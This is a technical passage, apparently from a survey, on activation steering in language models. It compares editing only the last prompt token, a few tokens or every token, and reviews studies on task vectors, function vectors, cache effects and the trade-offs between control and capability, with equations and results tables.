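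The part of the push along the axis moves the activation towards the concept. The sideways part can help or hinder, depending on how much of the wanted concept it contains compared with other concepts. Gao and colleagues summarise the sideways directions as a plane perpendicular to the axis, and the axis and plane together give the cylinder its name. A sideways push makes the concept appear sooner in some sectors of the plane and delays or suppresses the concept in others. The hypothesis implies that an engineer who knows a prompt's axis can calculate the size of the sideways push but can't predict whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis.

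Tests on 100 concepts partly supported this. When Gao and colleagues reduced the sideways part, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. Prompts with similar axes did not need similar strengths for the concept to appear (the correlation was −0.03). However, the sideways direction seems to have a small effect on average. In Gemma, the average loss, which measures how far the model is from producing a target answer, varied by 0.51 around the axis and by 6.05 along it. With randomly chosen axes and planes, it varied by 0.07 and 1.59 respectively. The proof that the helpful sectors are unpredictable assumes that the engineer knows only the axis and the steering vector, so other information about the prompt might make them predictable.

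### Templates, conversations and reasoning

If a chat template ends with a line break, editing the activations at that line break is a last-token intervention, even though the user didn't type it. The colon that Nguyen and colleagues add to their inputs is also the last token. The last word of the user's message comes several positions earlier, and an edit there can affect the answer only through attention.

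If the developer starts the answer with "Sure,", token $n$ is the comma, and a steering strength tuned at the line break may no longer be suitable.

In a conversation, every user message creates a new last prompt token. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the last prompt tokens of the first two turns. An engineer can edit $n_1$, $n_2$ or both. If the program keeps its cache between turns, the edit at $n_1$ still affects the second answer. If it discards the cache and processes the conversation again, the edit disappears unless the program repeats it. Either way, the first answer remains in the conversation as text, so its steered wording can still influence the second answer. The rule "edit every token after the prompt" is also ambiguous here, because the user's second message comes after the first prompt but is part of the second prompt.

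A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so the answer may begin thousands of tokens after the last prompt token. An engineer could instead edit the token that ends the thinking, but its position is unknown until the model generates it. Steering "every generated token" includes the thinking, whereas steering "every answer token" might not.

The position of an edit determines how long its effect has to last. Zhu and Zhu give models mathematics problems that require a particular format in the final line, and allow up to 4,096 tokens for the whole response. An edit at the last prompt token can succeed only if its effect lasts through all the working before that line, while an edit just before the line would need to influence only a few words.

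## Why changing one token can shape the whole answer

A last-token intervention edits one token in a prompt that may contain thousands, and the answer may run to thousands more. The argument that one edit can be enough has three premises:

1. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last prompt token.
2. The last prompt token has gathered, from the rest of the prompt, what the model is supposed to do.
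3. Later tokens attend to the edited token, or continue the opening that the edit produced.

### The first word

A transformer predicts the first token of its answer from its activations at the last prompt token, so editing those activations can directly change how the answer begins.

The first word of an answer may not matter much, however, since many answers open with "The" or "Here" whatever they go on to say. It has more influence when it commits the model to a particular kind of answer. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, a user asks how to adapt a published method to make isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. After an edit at only the last prompt token, the model writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse.

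### How the last prompt token gathers the task

Early evidence for premise 2 came from research on where models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

- In the normal run, they saved every activation.
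- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the fact.
- In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

If restoring an activation makes "Seattle" more probable again, that activation carries information the model uses. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points.

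Activations at the last prompt token also had strong effects, but only in the last layers. Attention mattered most at that token, while the feedforward networks (MLPs) mattered most at the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore propose that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the fact at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the last prompt token. If so, information reaches the last prompt token over successive layers, and an edit at a middle layer may be made before some of it arrives.

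Steering usually targets a task or manner of answering rather than a fact. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the last token also holds the task. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct answer is "Yellow". To separate the rule from the question, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", and saved the final arrow's activation at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved one. The second prompt contains no examples, so the model can get the rule only from the saved activation, which they call a task vector.

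Across 18 tasks and seven models, the substitution kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without it, accuracy was 10–20%. Some vectors were also close to words that describe the task. For naming capitals, the closest words in the vocabulary included "capital" and "cities", although the prompts contained neither.

Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. With examples that put verbs into the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it did the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. One activation at the last token can therefore override examples that the model can still attend to. But every answer in these experiments was one token long, so the results support premise 2 but don't test premise 3. Hendel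 and colleagues also replaced activations instead of adding to them, which is patching rather than steering.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added a vector instead, and traced which attention heads bring the task to the last token. For each task they made a second set of prompts with the example outputs shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed a rule. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output at the last token with its average over correct prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the example outputs, which is what gathering the task would require. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector for task $t$:

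$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected heads, and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on correct prompts. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, averaged over six tasks, when Todd and colleagues added a vector at the last prompt token.

| Added at the last prompt token | No examples in the prompt | Shuffled examples |
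|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| Average activation on correct prompts | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |

These percentages cover only questions the model answered correctly given ten correct examples. The function vector therefore recovers a little over half of what the examples provide. It works when added in early and middle layers, but its effect falls sharply in late ones. Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers computation in later layers rather than directly raising the scores of particular words.

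They also tested the vector for opposites in ordinary sentences. With the prompt 'The word "x", means', it raised the share of continuations containing the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%. They added the vector at every generated token as well as at the last prompt token, so this test shows that the vector works outside its original format, but not that the effect of a single edit lasts.

Later work has kept the basic finding but left its explanation open. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), function vectors tend to appear in middle layers and remain effective when the prompt's wording varies. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a task vector has formed only if the model does nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither. *Understanding Task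 Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but says the mechanism is still poorly understood. It also cites evidence that combining activations from several layers and several arrow tokens gives a better vector, which suggests that no single activation holds the whole task.

### What stays at earlier tokens

A more direct objection to premise 2 comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave a small GPT-2 model reviews of the form "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads carry sentiment straight from "great" and "loved" to the last token. Others first collect it at the final "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and it then passes from there to the last token. The researchers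 found that sentiment is also collected at commas, full stops and names.

To measure how much a model relies on sentiment summarized at commas, researchers removed the sentiment direction from its activations on real film reviews. The model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance when they removed the direction everywhere, and 36%, nearly half as much, when they removed it only at commas.

These summaries limit what a last-token intervention can do, because the edit can't change the activations at earlier commas. To make a response to a hostile review sound cheerful, for example, the edit has to outweigh the hostility recorded there. The conflicting-task test of Hendel and colleagues shows that this is possible for a one-token answer, but in a longer answer, each new token can attend to the unedited summaries again.

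### When an edit can replace an added word

Premise 3 requires later tokens to respond to the edited token. An instruction in a prompt can shape a whole answer even though it comes only at the start. Zhu and Zhu therefore ask when editing an existing token has the same effect on later attention as adding a token to the prompt.

Let $t$ be the last prompt token and $p$ an added one, such as "politely". When a later token attends to them, $a_t$ and $a_p$ are their attention weights before the head divides by the total, and $v_t$ and $v_p$ are their values. An edit that adds $r$ to the activation of $t$ changes both its weight and its value. It reproduces the effect of the added token if the new weight $a_t'$ and value $v_t'$ satisfy

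$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

The edited token then receives as much attention as the two tokens together, and its value is the weighted average of theirs. For example, suppose $t$ and $p$ have weights 1 and 3, and their values are the single numbers 2 and 6. The edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value of 5. It contributes 4 × 5 = 20 to the weighted sum, the same as 1 × 2 + 3 × 6.

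Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable edit exists and give its form:

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

The first part moves the activation of $t$ partway towards that of $p$, three quarters of the way in the example, which gives the right value. The second part uses a direction $z$ that changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value, and the number $c$ sets the attention weight correctly. The theorem assumes that such a direction exists, which is usually a mild assumption for a single head, because the value matrix compresses thousands of numbers into perhaps a hundred and so maps many directions to zero.

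The "fixed-state" assumptions are more demanding. The proof considers one attention head in one layer, holds the later token's query and all the other tokens' activations fixed, and omits position information and the rescaling step. In a working model, an edit at one layer changes the activations in the layers above, so their queries, keys and values change too. The theorem therefore helps explain why an edit could act like an added word, but it doesn't show that a steered model and a prompted model would write the same answer.

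Every later token also has its own query, so an edit that matches for one may not match for the next. The match still holds if the difference between the new query and the old one is perpendicular to two vectors: the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$, and the change that the edit makes to the key of $t$. If keys have 128 dimensions, the query can vary freely in at least 126 dimensions without breaking the match. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the nearest query that meets this condition.

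Adding more words or editing more tokens can introduce further constraints that make the match harder to keep. Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with position information and rescaling in place. The error increased with distance from the matching set, and usually with the number of added words or edited tokens. Spreading an edit over more tokens therefore doesn't necessarily make it imitate a prompt better.

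A real layer has many heads, and one edit has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where each head has an edit that matches it, but no single edit matches both. In other cases, the heads' errors cancel when the model combines their outputs.

The matching edit also depends on the prompt and the added word, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for every prompt. On 100 safety examples, edits fitted to imitate a safety instruction pointed partly in the same direction as the difference-in-means vector. This result only loosely connects the theorem to the vectors people use.

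### Trading tokens for strength

The same analysis underlies the rule, introduced earlier, for matching weak edits at several tokens with one stronger edit. Suppose an engineer steers three tokens at a strength of 0.1, and a later token gives them attention weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. To get the same effect from the first token alone, the engineer needs a strength of

$$\beta^* = 0.1 \times \frac{0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15}{0.05} = 0.6$$

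The second token alone would need 0.3, and the third 0.2.

The match is only approximate because an edit also changes the attention weights. Suppose each unit of strength raises a token's attention score by 1. At a strength of 0.6, the first token's weight rises from 0.05 to about 0.088, so it contributes about 0.053 of the vector. The three weak edits together contribute about 0.032, so the single edit overshoots by more than 60%.

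Zhu and Zhu give an upper limit for the error. For positive strengths $\lambda$ at several tokens and $\beta$ at one, it is

$$\text{error} \le \frac{|c|}{4}\Big[\,d\,(\lambda + \beta) + (\lambda^2 + \beta^2)\,\lVert W_V r \rVert\,\Big]$$

In this formula, $c$ is the change in attention score per unit of strength, $d$ is the largest distance between any two tokens' values, and $W_V r$ is what the vector adds to a value. Unless $c$ is zero, the limit grows with the square of $\beta$. A single edit to a token that receives little attention needs a large $\beta$ to compensate, so the rule is least reliable for these tokens.

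### Two ways for an effect to last

Suppose again that an edit makes the model open with "Sorry" and the model goes on to refuse. Later tokens may be attending to the altered keys and values in the cache, or the word "Sorry" may be enough by itself to produce the refusal, as it would be if a developer had typed it.

An experimenter could test the two routes separately. To test the text alone, they could keep "Sorry" but restore the original cache. To test the cache alone, they could keep the altered cache but replace "Sorry" with the original opening. Zhu and Zhu found that brief edits often kept much of the effect of full steering, but they acknowledge that their behavioural experiments do not distinguish the two routes. Two other studies come close to isolating one route each.

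The evidence for text comes from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics, with one vector at one layer in each training run. A vector added after the last layer can change the probabilities of the next token, but no later layer computes keys and values from it. It therefore affects the cache only by changing which tokens the model writes.

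In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3% to 29.4%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. The vector's largest effect was to make "To" more probable as the first token of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, which shows that adding one word can improve a whole solution.

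In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the effect was weaker, and the favoured opening was "Step". When the program always picked the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector acts on every token, so it also disturbs later steps and may do harm there.

The opening word explains less of the gain when the vector acts at a middle layer. A vector at layer 14 raised Qwen's accuracy to 40.0%, and the gain from "To" is less than half as large. But the vector was active at every token, so the rest could come from continued steering rather than from the cached effect of an early edit.

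The evidence for the cache comes from Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state is a cell in a two-by-two grid plus one extra bit. The cell depends only on which moves were made, but the bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. The task had two versions with different rules for the bit, one from the quaternion group and one from the dihedral group of order eight.

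They edited the activation at the token where the model had written the current bit:

$$h' = h + \Pi\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

The true state is $s$, and $\tilde{s}$ is the same cell with the opposite bit. $\Pi$ projects the difference in their mean activations, $\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)$, onto a 16-dimensional subspace. The written token stays the same. If the model computes from the edited state, it should apply the next move to $\tilde{s}$ rather than $s$.

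It did so 80% of the time in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral one, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Two further tests ruled out that the edit merely supplied an answer. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited state but changed the next move, the model's answer changed to fit the new move. They also transplanted an activation from another sequence whose next bit was different. The model's answer fit the move in its own sequence in 80% of the quaternion cases and 90% of the dihedral ones, and matched the transplanted sequence's next bit in the rest.

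The edit changed the token's activation but not its text, so it could affect the next state only through attention to that activation. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the next bit's position to the edited token, removed 94% of the effect. In the dihedral version, the effect was spread across more connections, and blocking four of them removed 69%.

The edit also continued to affect the model when it wrote its own sequence of states. The final answer followed the edited state in 85% of dihedral cases and 72% of quaternion cases. By then the model had also written states consistent with the edit, so the effect could have persisted partly through that text.

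This is strong evidence that a single edit can take effect through the cache, but the model had learned to keep its state at that token. The original model, and a version trained only on final answers, stayed at chance in the same test. After the same training, Mistral 7B gave results similar to Qwen's. An ordinary chat model may not keep a comparable state at its last prompt token.

### Does steering write a natural state?

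A successful edit may put the model into the state it would have reached if the prompt had asked for the behaviour. Shih and colleagues call this the correspondence hypothesis and test it with function vectors.

They first tried function vectors on the quaternion task, where the vectors produced the wanted next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for state editing. Yet the two edits had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that holds the state. The function vector had therefore made a largely different change, although someone looking only at the output would think it had changed the same state.

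The main test used two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each model got 64 new questions, and each question had two prompts, one with ten correct examples and one with the same examples shuffled. The edits being tested changed only the last token of the shuffled prompt, at layer 7 in Qwen or layer 8 in Llama. The reference replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at that layer and every later one, and made the models prefer the right answer in all 64 cases. The table shows how much each edit favoured the right answer over a wrong one, as a fraction of the reference's effect.

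| Edit at the last prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, this layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its tuned strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
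| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The function vector does not seem to work by recreating the natural activation, because transplanting that activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the reference effect. The function vector also had almost no effect when scaled to the size of the natural change, meaning the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. At the strength where it did work, it was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

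In Llama, only the vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the right one, so success there doesn't show that the vector carried the task. Because the test starts from misleading examples, a large change to the activation might also raise the score just by weakening their influence.

The choice of layer may explain why this transplant failed when Hendel and colleagues had transferred a task with one activation at one layer. Hendel and colleagues picked the layer at which their transplant worked best. Shih and colleagues picked the layer at which the function vector worked best, and the attention heads from which they built their vectors lie in later layers than the ones they edited. The last token's activation probably didn't yet contain the task when they replaced it, and later layers could then add the wrong task from the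 shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may build a natural task state later in the network, at other tokens, or across several activations. Their experiment shows that the function vector doesn't restore the natural activation where it is added, but it doesn't rule out a natural task state.

The next few layers could convert a large unnatural push into a natural state. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. The subtraction removes the vector but leaves whatever the layers in between computed from it. If those layers had already set up the task, the vector's effect should survive the subtraction.

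The test covered 14 vectors, seven in each model, drawn from four word tasks. In every case, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless it was subtracted late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, and at layers 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. Through most of the layers, then, the model seems to depend on the vector itself still being present. The test follows an edit across the layers at one token, so it doesn't show whether later tokens keep responding to the edit through the cache.

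In another test, Shih and colleagues used the prompt to assign the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The vector's effect did not switch with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same label, so the vector does not act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

Both steering experiments used settings where function vectors were known to work, and the main comparison covered only one task and one layer per model. Function vectors also come from the outputs of selected attention heads, so the results may not apply to difference-in-means vectors, which researchers usually take from the layer they steer. The edit that changed the model's state was a difference in means, restricted to a small subspace and added at its natural size. Steering can therefore produce a natural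 state, at least in a model whose training has created one, but a changed answer alone does not show that it has.

The argument for editing only the last prompt token holds even if the model would never produce the edited state on its own. The edit only has to change the opening of the answer or affect later tokens when they attend to it, and a push far larger than any the model would produce can do both. Whether the model could produce the state matters more to researchers who use steering to learn how a model represents a task. To show that an edit has changed a state, they would also have to vary what the model does next and check that the result changes accordingly, as Shih and colleagues did with the moves.

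## Steering one token compared with steering every token

After a last-token intervention, the model generates the rest of its answer without further steering. This should protect its other abilities, but nothing corrects the answer if it drifts away from the intended behaviour. Experiments published in 2026 measure both effects.

### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token, five tokens and every token to the end of the answer, starting in each case at the last prompt token. They used four models (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion) and five tasks:

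- responding safely to harmful requests
- responding positively to negative text
- responding politely to impolite text
- ending a mathematics solution with the answer in a drawn box
- ending a mathematics solution with the answer in plain text

A language model judged whether each response showed the wanted behaviour, and it counted empty or unintelligible responses as failures. The researchers measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, for the first three tasks, and by the accuracy of the mathematics answers for the last two.

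The researchers computed each vector as the difference between two mean activations at the last prompt token. For the first three tasks, they used 100 examples with the quality and 100 without it. For the formats, they ran the model on the same 50 problems with and without a formatting instruction. They applied the vectors both by plain addition and by COAST, a method that rotates an activation to a chosen angle from the vector, keeps its length, and limits the change to other features.

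They chose the layer and strength on 50 tuning examples, trying nine layers and strengths from 0.01 to 10 times the usual length of an activation.

The rule described earlier, which selects the setting with the most control that keeps at least 80% of the unsteered capability, could make full steering look more damaging than it would at a gentler setting. If a method gains control by losing capability, the rule favors stronger settings until the loss reaches 20%. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Zhu and Zhu plotted control against capability at different strengths on the safety task with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At similar levels of safety, steering one or five tokens preserved more capability than full steering. Making full steering stronger added little safety and reduced capability a lot, while extra strength partly made up for steering fewer tokens.

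Across all the models and tasks, steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering every token and preserved more capability. Steering every token still controlled behaviour better in some cases. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but preserved less capability.

Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so an instruction to do so matches that tendency, while an instruction to use plain text has to override it. If so, steering is most useful where an instruction goes against what a model already tends to do.

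The formatting tasks are the hardest test of a brief edit because only the last line of a long solution counts. The judge ignored any earlier appearance of the required phrase and rejected responses with text after it. Brief edits still influenced the format of that line. The vector came from the difference a formatting instruction makes at the last prompt token, so the edit may have put the model in a state like the one the instruction produces. The edit may also have changed the early text in a way that led to the right ending.

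An engineer could also weaken the steering gradually instead of stopping it. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, Zhu and Zhu tested a linear decrease, an exponential decrease, and two methods that set the strength from the model's own state. One of these, Dynamic Activation Composition, compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering and steers harder where they differ more. The other, Adaptive Activation Steering, uses a probe to measure the wanted concept and steers harder where it is weak. Some of these methods gave more control than a brief edit, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

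The exponential schedule was much closer to full steering than to a brief edit. At token $t$ its strength was

$$c_t = c_0\, e^{-t/128}$$

where $c_0$ is the starting strength. Over a 512-token answer, these strengths add up to about 126 edits at full strength. The result therefore says little about a schedule that fades within ten or twenty tokens.

### Training a vector for a few prompt tokens

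Bao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their trained prompt-only vectors.

Training the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$ saves them a search that on AXBENCH can mean generating 140 answers for every concept, ten at each of 14 strengths. It is harder than it sounds, because the edit is the product of the two. In one training step it changes by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

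If the first term is far larger than the second, the model learns a strength for a nearly random direction. If all three are large, training becomes unstable. Bao and colleagues work out how to keep each term at a moderate size as $n$, the number of entries in an activation, grows. The learning rates of $\alpha$ and $v$ should be inversely proportional to each other, and the starting strength should be a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, $n$ is 2,304, so $\sqrt{n}$ is 48. A multiple of 8 worked well there, giving a starting strength of 384 for a direction of length about one.

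The performance of full steering depends heavily on the training method. When the strength was fixed at 1 during training, full steering's combined AXBENCH score for concept, relevance and fluency was 0.072 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.024 on the 9-billion-parameter one. Joint training raised these scores to 0.736 and 0.821.

The researchers then compared sets of edited tokens on ten concepts per model. The table shows the best combined score for each set. For Qwen, it also shows the best score for the concept alone. All scores run from 0 to 2.

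| Tokens edited | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen, concept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and generated tokens | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First two | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Last two | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| First and last | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
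| First four and last four | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Last eight | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.24 |

Editing the whole prompt inserted the concept most strongly in Qwen but lowered the combined score, which suggests that it damaged relevance or fluency. Editing the last two prompt tokens beat full steering clearly in Qwen and slightly in the smaller Gemma, but in the larger Gemma it scored 0.71, against 0.86 for full steering. Adding edits at the start of the prompt raised the larger Gemma's score above 0.86. These are the best results from a search over training settings on only ten concepts, so small differences between rows mean little.

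Bao (2026) points out in the blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* that in a chat model the edited tokens mostly belong to the chat template. Gemma 2's prompts start with a beginning-of-text marker and a marker that opens the user's turn, and end with the word "model" and a line break. The first two tokens are the same in every prompt and no other text comes before them, so their activations are the same in every conversation. Editing them therefore puts the same altered keys and values in the cache every time, much as a soft prompt would.

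Bao also trained a prompt-only vector and a simple form of ReFT on the same concept. ReFT can adapt its edit to each input, but it learned almost the same direction as the vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.96. Bao attributes this to the template, because activations at template tokens are basically the same across prompts and leave ReFT nothing to adapt to. The activations are identical across prompts for the first two tokens, but the explanation is less convincing for the last two, which can attend to the user's question.

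In the larger evaluation, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, Bao and colleagues found that prompt-only steering did consistently better, though sometimes only slightly. The scores below are for vectors trained to reproduce example answers, with strength and direction trained together.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full steering | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
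| Prompt-only steering | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the prompt-only scores to 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102. This was enough to outperform prompting in Qwen but not in the larger Gemma.

### What full steering does to arithmetic

In the blog post's example of the damage, the concept was "references to video and multimedia content", and the question was about the book *The Art of Thinking Clearly*. Both methods introduced the concept, but only prompt-only steering produced a plausible answer. Under full steering, the model wrote that the book contains videos. With prompt-only steering, it wrote that the book often serves as the basis for videos.

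Bao and colleagues measured this damage on tinyGSM8K, a shortened set of arithmetic word problems. They steered each model towards 50 concepts unrelated to the problems. The table again shows results for the vectors trained to reproduce example answers, with accuracy in per cent and steering scores from 0 to 2.

| Method | Accuracy, Gemma 2B | Accuracy, Gemma 9B | Accuracy, Qwen 32B | Steering, Gemma 2B | Steering, Gemma 9B | Steering, Qwen 32B |
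|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | – | – | – |
| Full steering | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Prompt-only steering | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |

Full steering almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. On tinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the loss was smaller: Qwen fell from 74.0% to 41.1% with full steering and to 58.4% with prompt-only steering. A plausible reason is that full steering can cause an error at any token of a written calculation, while prompt-only steering doesn't act directly on those tokens. If each of 100 tokens had a 2% chance of ruining the solution, only 13% of solutions would avoid such an error.

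Still, prompt-only steering lowered Qwen's accuracy by nearly 19 points, while a written instruction lowered it by less than 4. The written instruction also expressed the concepts better in all three models. On this test, a trained vector worked much better when applied only to the prompt than when applied to every token, but a written instruction worked better than either.

The vectors were trained on short instructions, but the arithmetic prompts in the same test averaged around 1,000 tokens, so the four edited tokens made up only about 0.4% of the prompt. In the Gemma models, prompt-only steering scored about half as high as on AXBENCH, and lower than full steering. In Qwen, the score hardly changed, and prompt-only steering beat full steering. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's ability to incorporate a concept without losing quality. A four-token edit that works on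 short prompts can therefore lose much of its effect elsewhere, but the results do not show how much of the drop came from the longer prompts and how much from the different task.

Full steering also did better when the user's prompt opposed it. The researchers rewrote ordinary instructions to ask the model to leave the concept out. Prompting resisted these requests least. Full-strength steering at every token, trained on pairs of answers, resisted them best, presumably because it pushes towards the concept again at each new token. It also lowered scores on the capability tests the most. Reducing the strength to 80% or 50% did not solve this problem, and prompt-only steering offered a better balance of resistance and capability. A developer who cares mainly about resistance might still choose full steering.

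### Can the same vector serve for both?

Bao and colleagues warn against applying full-steering vectors, including difference-in-means vectors, to only a few prompt tokens. However, Zhu and Zhu apply difference-in-means vectors to one token and report good results.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. If the best directions for the two uses differ, a reused direction is probably not the best one available, but it can still change a response. Bao and colleagues also object that someone would have to search for a new strength, but that only takes extra work, which Zhu and Zhu do.

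The tasks also differ. AXBENCH tests whether steering can add specific content, such as references to video, to answers to unrelated instructions. Difference in means was already weak at this with full steering, so a poor result at one token would be little evidence about the effect of steering only that token. Refusal and politeness are broader behaviours that a model can often establish in its first words. Bao and colleagues did not test such behaviours, but expect prompt-only steering to work on them because they are easier to steer than specific content.

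The measures also differ. AXBENCH's combined score is zero if the answer ignores the instruction. In Zhu and Zhu's politeness task, the judge assessed only tone, so a courteous answer that didn't address the request would pass. Their capability test would detect a general loss of ability, but it used separate questions. A vector could therefore do well by their measure and badly by AXBENCH's.

Finally, a difference in means is not tied to full steering. A trained vector fits the tokens edited during its training, so one trained at every token is optimized to work through repeated small pushes. Zhu and Zhu compute their vectors without such training, from activations at the last prompt token, which is also the first token they steer. The most direct test would apply these vectors at one token on AXBENCH's concepts, with finely tuned strength, and compare them with vectors trained for that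 token.

### Steering where the text drifts

A third possibility is to steer only some of the generated tokens, chosen as the model writes. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different methods steer when each may edit the same share of generated tokens.

Their main method, CLABS, measures how far each activation already points in the wanted direction. It subtracts the average from a set of calibration examples and divides by their standard deviation, which gives an alignment $\hat{s}_t$. It then computes the shortfall $e_t$ from a target $s^*$, along with a running average $\bar{e}_t$ that gives recent shortfalls more weight:

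$$e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t, \qquad \bar{e}_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t$$

The probability of steering the token depends on both:

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

The program limits this value to between 0 and 1, then adds the steering vector with that probability and at a fixed strength. The constant $p_0$ sets the overall budget.

In the experiments, $s^*$ was 0.75, $\kappa_p$ was 1, and $\kappa_i$ and $\beta$ were both 0.2. This example uses an invented $p_0$ of −0.6 and a token with average alignment, so the shortfall is 0.75. If the running average was zero beforehand, it rises to 0.15, and the probability of steering is −0.6 + 0.75 + 0.03 = 0.18. If recent tokens had all fallen short by 0.75 too, the probability would be 0.30. The method therefore reacts more to a sustained drift than to a single stray word.

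Feedback of this kind can overcorrect and then swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS avoids this in a simplified model where alignment carries over from one token to the next by a factor $\phi$, and steering a token raises the next alignment by $g$. A sufficient condition is

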